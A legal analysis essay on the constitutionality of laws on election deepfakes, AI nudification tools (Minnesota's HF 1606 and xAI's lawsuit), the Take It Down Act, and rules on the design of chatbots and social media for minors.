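States reply that more speech, the usual remedy for false speech, does not work against deepfakes. Experts for California and Hawaii described deepfakes as "sticky", meaning the false impression persists, and said they spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. Hawaii's expert added that they are highly realistic. The Babylon Bee's expert in the Hawaii case answered that written misinformation is also convincing, sticky and quick to spread, and that studies have found crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its spread.

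Park sided with the plaintiffs on this point "[d]espite the competing evidence", which is a weak part of her decision. She was ruling without a trial, and by her own account a judge at that stage should only ask whether there is a genuine dispute, not weigh the evidence. The experts did seem to have a genuine dispute. Her other findings make this problem less important, because Hawaii offered no evidence about its existing laws, and its own expert agreed that teaching media literacy would help, objecting mainly that it would cost more than a ban.

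One of Minnesota's experts, Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, and Judge Provinzino struck his declaration from the case. His mistake has little bearing on whether corrections work, but losing the declaration left the state with less support for its argument.

The states' reply is most convincing for a fake that appears just before voting. Mendez's 2024 order quotes a 1927 opinion that recommends more speech "[i]f there be time" to expose the falsehood. Harris's campaign had more than three months to respond to Kohls's video. People who received the fake Biden call shortly before the New Hampshire primary had little time to learn it was fake. A ban that lasts 120 days, or from February to November, covers many deepfakes that a candidate would have time to answer. A law limited to the last few days before an election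 would fit the states' argument much better, although a judge could still object to its definition of harm.

### Laws that might survive

Mendez's suggestions for a narrower statute offer legislators some guidance, although he did not rule on whether any of them would be valid.

| Narrower law | Why it has a better chance | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on false statements about when, where or how to vote | Anyone can check the facts, so officials have little room to favour a side | A fake confession or endorsement |
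| A ban on lies that actually interfere with voting or coerce or intimidate voters | It requires real harm | A fake whose effect on voters nobody can prove |
| A right to sue only for candidates whom unprotected falsehoods have actually harmed | It resembles defamation law and prevents suits by strangers | Harm to the election itself, since a judgment may come years later |

A ban on lies about voting procedures has the strongest support. The Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The remark was not necessary to that decision, but lower courts would take it seriously. Such a law would not need to mention AI, because a false polling date is as harmful in a text message as in a cloned voice.

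A law limited to false statements about voting procedures would still miss some dangerous fakes. A faked call in the president's voice that only asked supporters to stay home might contain no such statement. A state could instead prosecute the caller for impersonating an official to keep people from voting, which is closer to the harmful lies that *Alvarez* left open to punishment. Neither approach would cover Kohls's video, which did not tell people when or whether to vote.

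## Can a state ban the tool that makes fake nude images, or only the sharing of them?

Judges have been much more willing to uphold laws on intimate images than laws on election deepfakes. Most of the intimate-image laws they have upheld punish people who share an image, and courts are more doubtful about punishing someone who only makes or keeps one. In 2026 Minnesota took a new approach and banned services that let users make fake nudes, whether or not anyone shares the result. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, and in October a federal appeals court suspended the law without giving reasons.

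### Why states may punish sharing

Minnesota's leading case on intimate images, *State v. Casillas* (2020), involved a real video. Michael Casillas used his former girlfriend's passwords to get into her online accounts, found a recording of her having sex with another man, and threatened to release it. She later received a screenshot showing that the video had been sent to 44 people and posted online. Prosecutors charged him under a state law against sharing private sexual images without consent.

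The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the law, reversing a lower court that had found it overbroad. The court applied strict scrutiny rather than treating the images as unprotected speech. The law survived because the harm to victims was severe and the legislature had written the law narrowly. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant shared the image intentionally, that viewers could identify the person in it, and that the defendant knew or should have known that the person did not consent and had expected privacy. The law also exempted images shared for purposes such as medical treatment, reporting a crime or informing the public about a matter of public interest.

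The supreme courts of Vermont and Indiana also upheld similar laws under strict scrutiny. The Illinois Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny in 2019 because it saw its state's law as a privacy rule, like those that stop a hospital from publishing medical records.

The privacy argument is weaker for a fake than for a real photograph, since a fake reveals nothing true about the victim's body. But a realistic fake can humiliate someone as badly, and viewers who believe it will think they have learned something private. A state can therefore use arguments from defamation law as well as privacy law, though the defamation argument is weaker for fakes that are clearly labeled than for those that pass as real.

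### The Take It Down Act

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a real or fake intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers computer-made images, which it calls "digital forgeries," only if a reasonable viewer could not tell them from authentic ones. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher caused or meant to cause harm, and that the image does not concern a matter of public interest. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

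These limits resemble the ones that led the court to uphold Minnesota's law in *Casillas*, so the criminal part of the act has a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. The platform provisions are more vulnerable to one. Covered platforms have had to run a removal process since May 19, 2026, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)*. They must take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

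The removal rule lacks the criminal law's exception for matters of public concern. It also protects a platform from liability for removing lawful material in good faith, but gives the person who posted the material no right to contest the removal. A platform with two days to decide will often find it safer to delete a newsworthy picture than to leave it up.

Neither part of the act forbids anyone to make a fake nude or to offer software that does so.

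### Making and keeping images

Legislatures have gone furthest in restricting private possession when the images show children. A state may punish someone for keeping child sexual abuse material even at home, because children are abused to make it. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court considered whether the same rule could apply to images made without using real children.

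Congress had banned images that "appear to be" of a minor in sexual conduct, including wholly computer-made ones. The government argued that such images could stimulate abusers and help them seduce children, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove which images were real. The Court struck down the ban 6–3. Justice Kennedy wrote that the images recorded no crime and that making them created no victims. He also rejected the argument about proof, because it would have let the government ban lawful images to make unlawful ones easier to prosecute.

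Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought the answer might change if defendants began to escape conviction by claiming that real images were computer-made. Image generators have made that claim far more plausible than it was in 2002.

*Ashcroft* left open the status of altered pictures of real, identifiable children, which another part of the same statute covered. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that will hear xAI's case, considered one in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). A man had put his 11-year-old half-sister's face on a picture of an adult having sex, then sent it to her. The court did not place the picture in an unprotected category, because no child had been abused to make it. But it upheld the charge under strict scrutiny because of the harm to the girl.

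*Anderson* helps Minnesota by confirming that a state has a compelling interest in protecting a real person from a fake sexual image. But the defendant had sent the image to someone, so the case does not show that a state could punish a person just for creating one.

*United States v. Anderegg* (2025) comes closer to that question. Prosecutors alleged that Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, used the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children who did not exist and sent some to a 15-year-old boy. The law they charged him under, which Congress passed after *Ashcroft*, covers obscene images of minors even if no real child appears in them.

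Federal trial judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, which protects a person who keeps obscene films at home. He let the charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead, along with the charge of sending obscene material to a minor. The government appealed the dismissal to the Seventh Circuit.

Peterson's decision is narrower than a right to make anything in private, because it treats possession differently from production, even when one person does both on the same computer. It also concerns images of imaginary children. A man who keeps a fake nude of his neighbour could cite *Stanley* too, but the neighbour is a real person with her own interests.

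*Stanley* helps a company even less, because the Supreme Court held in 1971 that a person's right to keep obscene material at home does not give anyone else a right to supply it. Minnesota might therefore be able to regulate the supplier of some images that it could not punish a user for keeping. But that argument covers only obscene images, and most nudity is not obscene.

### What Minnesota's law forbids

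Minnesota's law, HF 1606, passed the legislature with one vote against it. *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video so that it depicts an "intimate part" that does not appear in an original, unaltered image of an identifiable person. The result must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the identifiable person.

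The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) lists the intimate parts as the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". The legislature took this list from the state's sexual assault laws, which use it to describe where one person may not touch another without consent. The list works poorly for pictures because the inner thigh, though intimate to touch, is visible in ordinary photographs of sprinters.

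The act applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. They may not let a user access, download or use the service to nudify an image, and they may not nudify one on a user's behalf. The act also bans advertising such a service. It does not penalize the user who asks for the image.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The penalty depends on use of the tool, not on how many people see the result, though Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* warned that fines could mount with every view of a viral image. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

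The act never mentions artificial intelligence. It distinguishes between tools by exempting any service that requires "technical skill" from the user, which it defines as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment". Photoshop is probably exempt when someone uses it to forge a nude by hand, but a service that makes one from a typed request is not. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a nonpartisan summary for legislators, lists no other exemption from the ban.

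The text therefore lacks several limits that courts have relied on in cases about sharing:

- It has no exception for consent, so it covers an adult who wants a fake nude of herself.
- It has no exception for art, satire, journalism, science or medicine. An artist's skill can exempt a tool, but an artistic purpose cannot.
- It does not require the company to know about the image or to intend any harm.
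- It does not protect a company that took reasonable precautions.
- It applies even if nobody shares the image.

Even the state has sometimes been unclear about that last feature. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) described HF 1606 as a ban on "the publication of AI-nudified images", which would have been much easier to defend than the actual law.

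The act's effect on open-weight models is unclear. A website that lets people download an image model could be "allowing" them to use it for nudification, and its operator cannot disable a feature on someone else's computer. The operator could argue that installing and running the model takes technical skill, but the definition refers to skill in controlling the output, and a user may only need to type a sentence once the software is running.

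### The lawsuit

xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, on July 27, 2026, five days before the law was due to take effect. Its image tool, Grok Imagine, makes and edits pictures on request. The company did not defend non-consensual nudes. It accepted that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing them, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk’s company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026). But it argued that the act punished AI companies for helping users make a large amount of protected speech as well.

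On July 29 the company asked for an emergency order. Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused two days later. His *Order* (2026) cites the company's delay. The governor had signed the law nearly three months earlier, and Frank thought a company facing immediate harm would have sued sooner.

The U.S. Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the case on August 18. It argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry, but it took no side on whether Frank should suspend the law (Constantin, 2026, *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*). States can generally go further than Congress, so the difference between the laws does not by itself show a First Amendment violation. It could still help xAI under strict scrutiny, because a narrower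 federal law is evidence that a less restrictive approach exists.

Frank held a hearing on August 19 and refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, again relying mainly on xAI's delay. Ellison's lawyers had pointed out that opponents of Minnesota's new ban on prediction markets, which also took effect on August 1, had sued early enough to get a ruling before that date. Frank also found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State".

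He did not decide whether the law was constitutional or whether xAI was likely to win. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and promised to consider them fully. But he showed some sympathy for the state's approach, calling the ban on supplying these tools "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" (quoted in Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*).

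Courts usually presume irreparable harm in speech cases, but the Eighth Circuit has recently been stricter. Earlier in 2026, in *Maixner v. Eidsness*, it reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed that harm without evidence. Frank followed that decision and the Eighth Circuit's ruling on Mary Franson's late challenge to the election deepfake law.

xAI appealed on the day of the ruling. Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, so the company asked the Eighth Circuit to do it. On October 2 the court agreed. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

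The appeals court's order is a single unexplained sentence, so it doesn't show how the judges view the First Amendment question. It is mildly encouraging for xAI, because a court that suspends a law during an appeal usually thinks the challenger has a good chance of winning. But the judges may only have disagreed with Frank about the delay, which xAI had disputed, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). They may also have wanted to keep matters as they were until they could hear full argument.

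The order's reach is also uncertain. News reports describe the whole law as suspended, but xAI had asked the trial court only to block enforcement against xAI itself. The company sued only the attorney general, so the order may not stop a victim from bringing a private suit.

### Whether the law regulates a product or a picture

Ellison's main argument is that HF 1606 regulates what a product can do. In the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), his lawyers note that xAI calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and describes its output as images "that users create". They argue that the company is not speaking when it supplies the tool, so it has no First Amendment claim of its own. Jess Hanson, the bill's House sponsor, similarly told MPR News that the Constitution does not protect "providing a tool like that".

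xAI had compared itself to a newspaper that won a 1983 case against Minnesota's tax on paper and ink. Ellison's lawyers answered that the newspaper was a speaker and xAI is not. That is a fair distinction, since xAI is closer to a seller of ink. But a ban on ink would still restrict what the ink seller's customers could publish, and someone would be able to challenge it.

Ellison denies that xAI can be that challenger. A company normally needs a close relationship with the people whose rights it asserts, and his lawyers argue that xAI opposes its own users because its policies already forbid them to nudify real people. This argument works for users who want non-consensual nudes, but not for a user who wants a picture of a shirtless politician, which xAI is willing to make and the law may prevent. In *Garcia*, the Florida chatbot case, Judge Conway let a company in a similar position assert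 its users' rights.

The state also relies on *Corley*, about the program that unlocked DVDs, and on the New Jersey case about files for printing guns. Ellison's lawyers argue that nudification is a function, as unlocking a DVD or printing a gun is.

Grok Imagine makes pictures, unlike a program that unlocks DVDs or a file that helps make a gun. To tell whether the tool has performed the forbidden function, someone has to look at the picture and see what and whom it shows. If a state could avoid the First Amendment by calling that function a product feature, it could also ban a "mockery feature" that draws the governor as a pig.

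Ellison's lawyers also argue that nudity is not inherently expressive, citing rulings that let cities ban nude dancing. But those cities had banned all public nudity, not just nude dancing. Jacksonville, Florida, barred drive-in cinemas from showing films with bare breasts or buttocks on screens visible from the street, and the Supreme Court struck down that rule in 1975 as a content-based restriction. HF 1606 is closer to the Jacksonville rule because it applies to images according to what they depict.

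However, the act applies regardless of the politics of the person depicted, so unlike a law against mocking the governor, it does not favor one side of a public question. Strict scrutiny would probably still apply, but the state would not have to justify viewpoint discrimination.

### When the harm happens

Under either test, Minnesota has to explain why laws against sharing are not enough. It argues that harm occurs as soon as the image exists. Ellison's lawyers add that a service such as Grok Imagine always shares the image with at least one person, the user who asked for it.

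Legislators heard from three women whose photographs the same man had turned into fake nudes. One, Jessica Guistolise, testified that a friend of 20 years had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and made pornographic images and videos of her and more than 80 other women. She was afraid to leave the house for weeks, and at restaurants she looks around and wonders who knows about the images. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work.

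Their evidence shows that the injury begins well before an image spreads widely, but part of it comes from fear about who has the image. A law against sharing reduces that fear without removing it. The state's claim is harder to accept when the subject never learns the image exists. A court that found a legal injury there would have to explain why a private drawing of the same person does not cause one.

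HF 1606 complicates the argument that creation alone violates someone's dignity. A nude that a skilled forger makes by hand should violate it too, yet the act exempts the forger's software. The state can defend that exemption by pointing to the volume of images that AI tools produce. An advocate for RAINN, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, gave legislators a study of an image-editing tool on a social media site. It estimated that users made about 3 million realistic sexualised images in the tool's first 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children. That is about 190 images a minute, which no group of people using Photoshop could have matched.

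The state's lawyers argue that laws on sharing don't stop the images at their source, and compare them to buckets under a leaking pipe. More than half of victims don't know who made their images, according to material given to legislators, so there is often nobody to prosecute. xAI reported suspending 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sending 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which led to at least 244 arrests. The company cited those numbers as proof that it enforces its rules, but they also show how much illegal use continues despite existing laws.

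Ellison's lawyers cite *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let film companies sue the makers of file-sharing software, to support acting against the supplier. They quote the Court's observation that suing every infringer may be impossible. But Grokster lost because it had promoted its software for copying films and music illegally. The Court did not make companies liable merely because people could misuse their products. The case therefore supports a law against apps that advertise with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want", but gives much less support to strict liability for a general image editor.

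### How much lawful material the ban covers

xAI's overbreadth argument depends on examples. Its complaint included pictures of Donald Trump and Musk in scant clothing, and one of two heavily built governors as sumo wrestlers. The company also objected that the law covers images that people make of themselves, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Ellison's lawyers answered that the realism test "fully exempts parody and satire", since nobody takes parody for fact. They probably read the act too generously. The test in HF 1606 is whether the body part seems to belong to the person, not whether the event seems to have happened. A viewer may know that two governors never wrestled and still believe that the bare chests in the picture are theirs. The same lawyers also suggested that someone who wants a shirtless strongman satire could make it in Photoshop, but nobody would need that advice if the act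 exempted satire.

They defended the law's breadth on two other points where they could have narrowed it. They wrote that the law covers a picture in which software puts a clothed person into a Speedo, but not a photograph of a swimmer who poses in one. On that reading, an online shop could face a penalty for letting a customer upload her photograph and see herself in a bikini, even if she consented.

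On consent, they argued that an adult who wants a nude of herself can take a photograph. They borrowed this argument from *Green v. Department of Justice*, a 2024 case in which the appeals court in Washington reasoned that a teacher barred from unlocking a DVD could show the class the same film with an ordinary player. The comparison is weaker here because the class would still see the same film, while a nude photograph would not give a woman a picture of herself as a Renaissance goddess.

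xAI's examples alone may not win the case, because *Moody v. NetChoice* requires the company to weigh them against the law's lawful uses. Ellison's lawyers point out that xAI gave no figures for the lawful images that the act would block. The state argues that the First Amendment does not protect AI-made sexual images of children or non-consensual nudes of adults, citing *Casillas* for the nudes. But the court in *Casillas* declined to call such images unprotected and upheld the law under strict scrutiny, and *Ashcroft* protected some computer-made images of children. The state can therefore ban much of this material only through a carefully written statute.

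Civil liberties groups have sympathized with the bill's aim but doubted its wording. The ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) supported the bill in February. By September, according to Klasfeld, the ACLU of Minnesota and FIRE were among the groups that thought some of the language went too far.

### How Grok changed in Minnesota

xAI altered its product before any court ruled on the law's merits. It said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added location controls, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. It also reported that it was moderating over 10 percent more of the image-editing prompts from Minnesota.

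The state can argue from these facts that the burden is modest, because a company can remove one ability from a general tool without withdrawing the tool. xAI can use the same facts to argue that a company facing a $500,000 penalty for each mistake will block more than the law requires. The Supreme Court had the same worry about booksellers in *Smith v. California*.

xAI's figure does not show how many of the newly blocked requests were lawful, and the company had an interest in making the burden look heavy. A sample of refused prompts, sorted by whether the pictures would have been legal, would be much better evidence on both the overbreadth claim and the state's defence.

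The law's effect on smaller services is less clear. Some apps were still making explicit images after August 1, according to FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*. A capability restriction works best against identifiable companies with assets to lose. An anonymous website built to make fake nude images of strangers may ignore it, and the state would then have the same trouble finding the culprit that led it to target tools.

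### A redraft

Minnesota could keep the ban on tools and still answer most of xAI's objections. A narrower main rule might read:

> A person who owns or controls a service must not knowingly, or by failing to take reasonable precautions, allow a user to make a realistic image that shows an identifiable individual's uncovered genitals, anus or female nipple, or shows the individual in a sexual act, if the individual is a minor or has not consented. This section does not apply to an image made for medical or educational use, or to one that comments on a matter of public concern and that a reasonable viewer would not take for a record of a real event.

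| Change | Objection it would answer | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts and sexual acts replace the list from the assault laws | The act covers swimwear and shirtless men | Humiliating fakes in underwear or a bikini would be lawful to make |
| Consent of an adult | The act bars people from making images of themselves | Users could lie, and companies would need a way to check |
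| Knowledge or a lack of reasonable precautions | A careful company is liable for a user's trick | Victims would have to prove what the company knew or failed to do |
| Exception for medicine, education and evident satire | The act ignores the value of an image | People who harass women in politics would claim to be satirists |

The consent exception might matter more in court than in practice. Companies cannot easily verify that the woman in a photograph is the person who uploaded it, so many would still refuse to generate any nude of a real person, as xAI's policy already requires. But that would be their choice, and the statute would no longer prohibit a picture that harms nobody.

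The rule on precautions would have the largest effect. xAI could defend itself by showing how its filters work and how often they fail, and a company that had done little testing could face heavy penalties. Judges would also have to decide which precautions are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

These changes would bring the act much closer to the law in *Casillas*, but they would not answer the objection that Minnesota should punish sharing instead. A legislature could partly answer that objection by limiting the ban to services designed or marketed for nudification. This would follow *Grokster* and affect almost no lawful speech. But it would also exempt general tools such as Grok Imagine unless their owners promoted them for that use, which would defeat much of what Minnesota wanted.

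The Minnesota Supreme Court could make one of the repairs without the legislature, by limiting "intimate part" to uncovered parts of the body. Ellison's lawyers have suggested that the federal court ask it what the phrase means if the meaning is unclear. The state court would have much more trouble adding a consent exception, because the act contains no words about consent for it to interpret.

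## How far may a law dictate the design of a chatbot or platform?

Minnesota tried to remove one ability from image tools. Other laws allow a service but dictate parts of its design, such as how it ranks posts, when it shows a reminder, or what a chatbot must do if a teenager mentions suicide. Courts have reviewed many such rules for social media and hardly any for chatbots, so the social media cases are the best available guide. In those cases, rules about a product's features have usually fared better than rules about what users may see.

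### What *Moody* decided

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social media companies from suppressing opinions the companies disliked. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. Florida, among other things, barred platforms from making posts by or about political candidates less prominent. Both states also required platforms to explain their decisions to the users affected. One appeals court ruled against Florida, while another ruled for Texas, reasoning that moderating posts is not speech.

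In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, but both sides had argued as if the laws applied only to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Justice Kagan wrote that a court may strike down a whole law only if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The lower courts had not examined how the laws might affect Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy or payments between friends on Venmo.

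Five justices also explained why Texas would probably lose over the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. A company that compiles other people's speech into an expressive product has First Amendment rights in that product, as a newspaper does in its opinion page. Facebook and YouTube publish detailed rules about posts they disfavour, such as hate speech and vaccine misinformation, and write algorithms to apply them. It made no difference to the justices that the platforms accept nearly all other posts.

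Masnick reports in *Moody stories* that in June 2026 the Florida trial judge, Robert Hinkle, again described content moderation as protected but refused to rule for either side without a trial.

### When software makes the choice

In a footnote to the majority opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* infers that *Moody* does not cover most social media ranking. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, similarly concludes that the justices signalled protection only for curation that enforces a platform's own guidelines.

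Those readings may be too narrow. Kagan acknowledged that Facebook and YouTube mostly rank posts by each user's interests and past activity. She still treated their feeds as expressive, because the companies' own standards also shaped the rankings.

Four justices have raised the question of whether an AI system's decisions are expressive, and none has resolved it. Justice Barrett asked about an AI tool that decides for itself what is "hateful", a question that later influenced Judge Conway in *Garcia*. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, observed that even the people who build AI systems don't fully understand the systems' decisions, and he asked whether those decisions are as expressive as an editor's.

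A developer that writes a policy on what its model should refuse, then trains the model to follow it, is doing something similar to what Facebook does when it applies its content standards. The developer has more influence over the result because it shapes every sentence, while Facebook chooses among posts written by others. But a chatbot's reply may have no human author, unlike a post in a feed.

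The comparison is weaker for a companion chatbot that a company has tuned mainly to keep people talking. That tuning resembles the feeds in Kagan's footnote, which give users whatever they appear to want. The same chatbot may also follow deliberate content policies, such as a rule against praising eating disorders. A court could protect those policies as editorial choices and still let a state regulate the tuning.

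### What a state may keep from children

Most laws on chatbot design aim to protect minors, who have First Amendment rights of their own. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a state has no "free-floating power" to restrict the ideas that children encounter. The studies California cited showed at most a correlation between violent games and small changes in behaviour, and one of the state's experts had found similar effects from cartoons.

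California also argued that games were different because the player takes part in the violence. Scalia answered that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the plot since 1969. A state that defends a chatbot law will face the same answer, although a chatbot, unlike a book, can remember a child's secrets and reply at any hour. One commentator in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* has compared suits over chatbots to *Brown*.

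The America First Policy Institute argues that a government may restrict a digital product or service whenever it may restrict the offline equivalent. This test leaves open which equivalent applies, since a companion chatbot could count as a toy, a novel or an unlicensed counsellor. *Brown* itself concerned a product sold in physical shops.

Sexual material is the main exception. States have long been able to stop shops from selling minors material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to buy it. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court applied that principle to a Texas law requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that it burdened adults only incidentally. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny.

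*Paxton* gives states firm support for requiring age checks on a chatbot built for explicit role play, and less support for requiring them on a general assistant that could write an erotic story but usually helps with homework. The Court did not say that a state could demand proof of age before people read about politics or talk to a fictional character.

Lower courts disagree about how far age checks may extend. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law that restricts minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, present the ruling as a sign that courts are extending *Paxton* beyond pornography. The same month, a federal judge in Nebraska blocked that state's age verification and parental consent rules for social media, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). He left in place a requirement to give parents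 a dashboard for monitoring a child's account.

### California's rules on feeds and features

The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) is the clearest attempt to separate features from content. It concerns California's SB 976, which restricts "addictive feeds", streams of other users' posts that a service selects using information about the viewer. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not show such a feed to a minor. It must also hide the number of likes on posts and keep the minor's own posts visible only to connected users.

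The judges treated the last two rules differently. They saw like counts as information, and found the rule hiding them content-based because it let a platform show a minor a post but not the number of likes it had. That rule failed strict scrutiny, since California could have encouraged voluntary filters or taught families to use them. The rule on private accounts faced only intermediate scrutiny, because the setting applies whatever a post says, and it passed.

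The judges said that the more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive. NetChoice lost the part of the case about feeds because it had described only a few of its members' feeds in any detail. Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own suits in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025).

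Judge Edward Davila refused to suspend the feed rules for them in August 2026. He agreed that moderation can be expressive, because a decision to remove self-harm videos reflects a moral judgment. But he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of what users seem to want (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A platform shows cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, not because the company favours them.

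Davila's reasoning would not transfer easily to a chatbot's answers. A teenager who loses a personalised feed can still search for the videos it would have shown. If a law forbids a chatbot from giving an answer, the user may have no other way to get that text. His reasoning would apply better to a law against training chatbots to maximise the length of conversations, as long as the law doesn't restrict their subjects.

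Courts can still block a rule about features. The trial court had blocked SB 976's limits on sending notifications to minors, and California did not appeal. Courts have split on time limits. Judge Davila left in force a default limit of one hour a day on minors' feeds, while another federal judge blocked Virginia's one-hour default for under-16s on social media in February 2026 (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*).

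California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act is broader, covering any online business that children are likely to use, with penalties of up to $7,500 per child for intentional violations. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked its requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. The ACLU of Northern California welcomed the ruling in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, arguing that the requirement would have made companies censor on the government's behalf.

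The trial judge later suspended the whole act, reasoning that a company has to examine its content to know whether children are likely to visit. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that order. The act lists six alternative signs of a young audience, and some require only figures on who uses the service. The act might therefore cover a ride-hailing app that is popular with teenagers but publishes nothing. NetChoice had not shown how the act would apply across such businesses, so its facial challenge failed.

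The judges also revived a requirement that companies estimate children's ages or give every user the privacy protections meant for children. But they kept the block on rules about children's data and "dark patterns", which are interface designs that manipulate people's choices, because those rules were too vague. The undefined terms included "materially detrimental", "best interests" and "well-being" (Marmor, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*). A law that simply required chatbots to act in a child's best interests would invite the same challenge.

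### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first state law with protections specifically for minors who use companion chatbots, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). The law covers systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

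Some of its duties control what a chatbot says about a subject, and others apply whatever the conversation is about.

| Duty on the operator | What it controls | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | A subject the chatbot must avoid | Strict scrutiny, if the output is speech |
| Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | A message the operator must deliver | Compelled speech, but brief and mostly factual |
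| For known minors, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct | Sexual content | Easier to defend, because states have more power over sexual material for minors |
| For known minors, give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | A short notice at fixed times | Easier to defend, though the advice to take a break is not a fact |
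| Tell users that the chatbot is artificial if they could reasonably believe it was human | A fact about the product | Easiest to defend |

The suicide protocol is the most important duty and the most open to constitutional challenge. It protects adults as well as children, and its wording could cover a discussion of *Romeo and Juliet* or of laws on assisted dying. The Minnesota Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), in which a man had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting suicide, even when the assistance consists of words.

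A protocol that covers only suicide instructions and encouragement directed at a user in distress would therefore be constitutionally safer than one that covers all discussion of suicide. Even the ban on encouragement could fail, though, in a court that followed the Minnesota Supreme Court. California has some flexibility because SB 243 requires a protocol but does not prescribe particular answers. An operator could read it as allowing literary and political discussion of suicide.

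SB 243's exemptions may also be a weakness. The law exempts video game characters only if they cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or matters unrelated to the game. A challenger could argue that its coverage depends on topic, which would subject every duty, including the break reminder, to strict scrutiny. The state would reply that the exemption identifies products unlikely to become companions.

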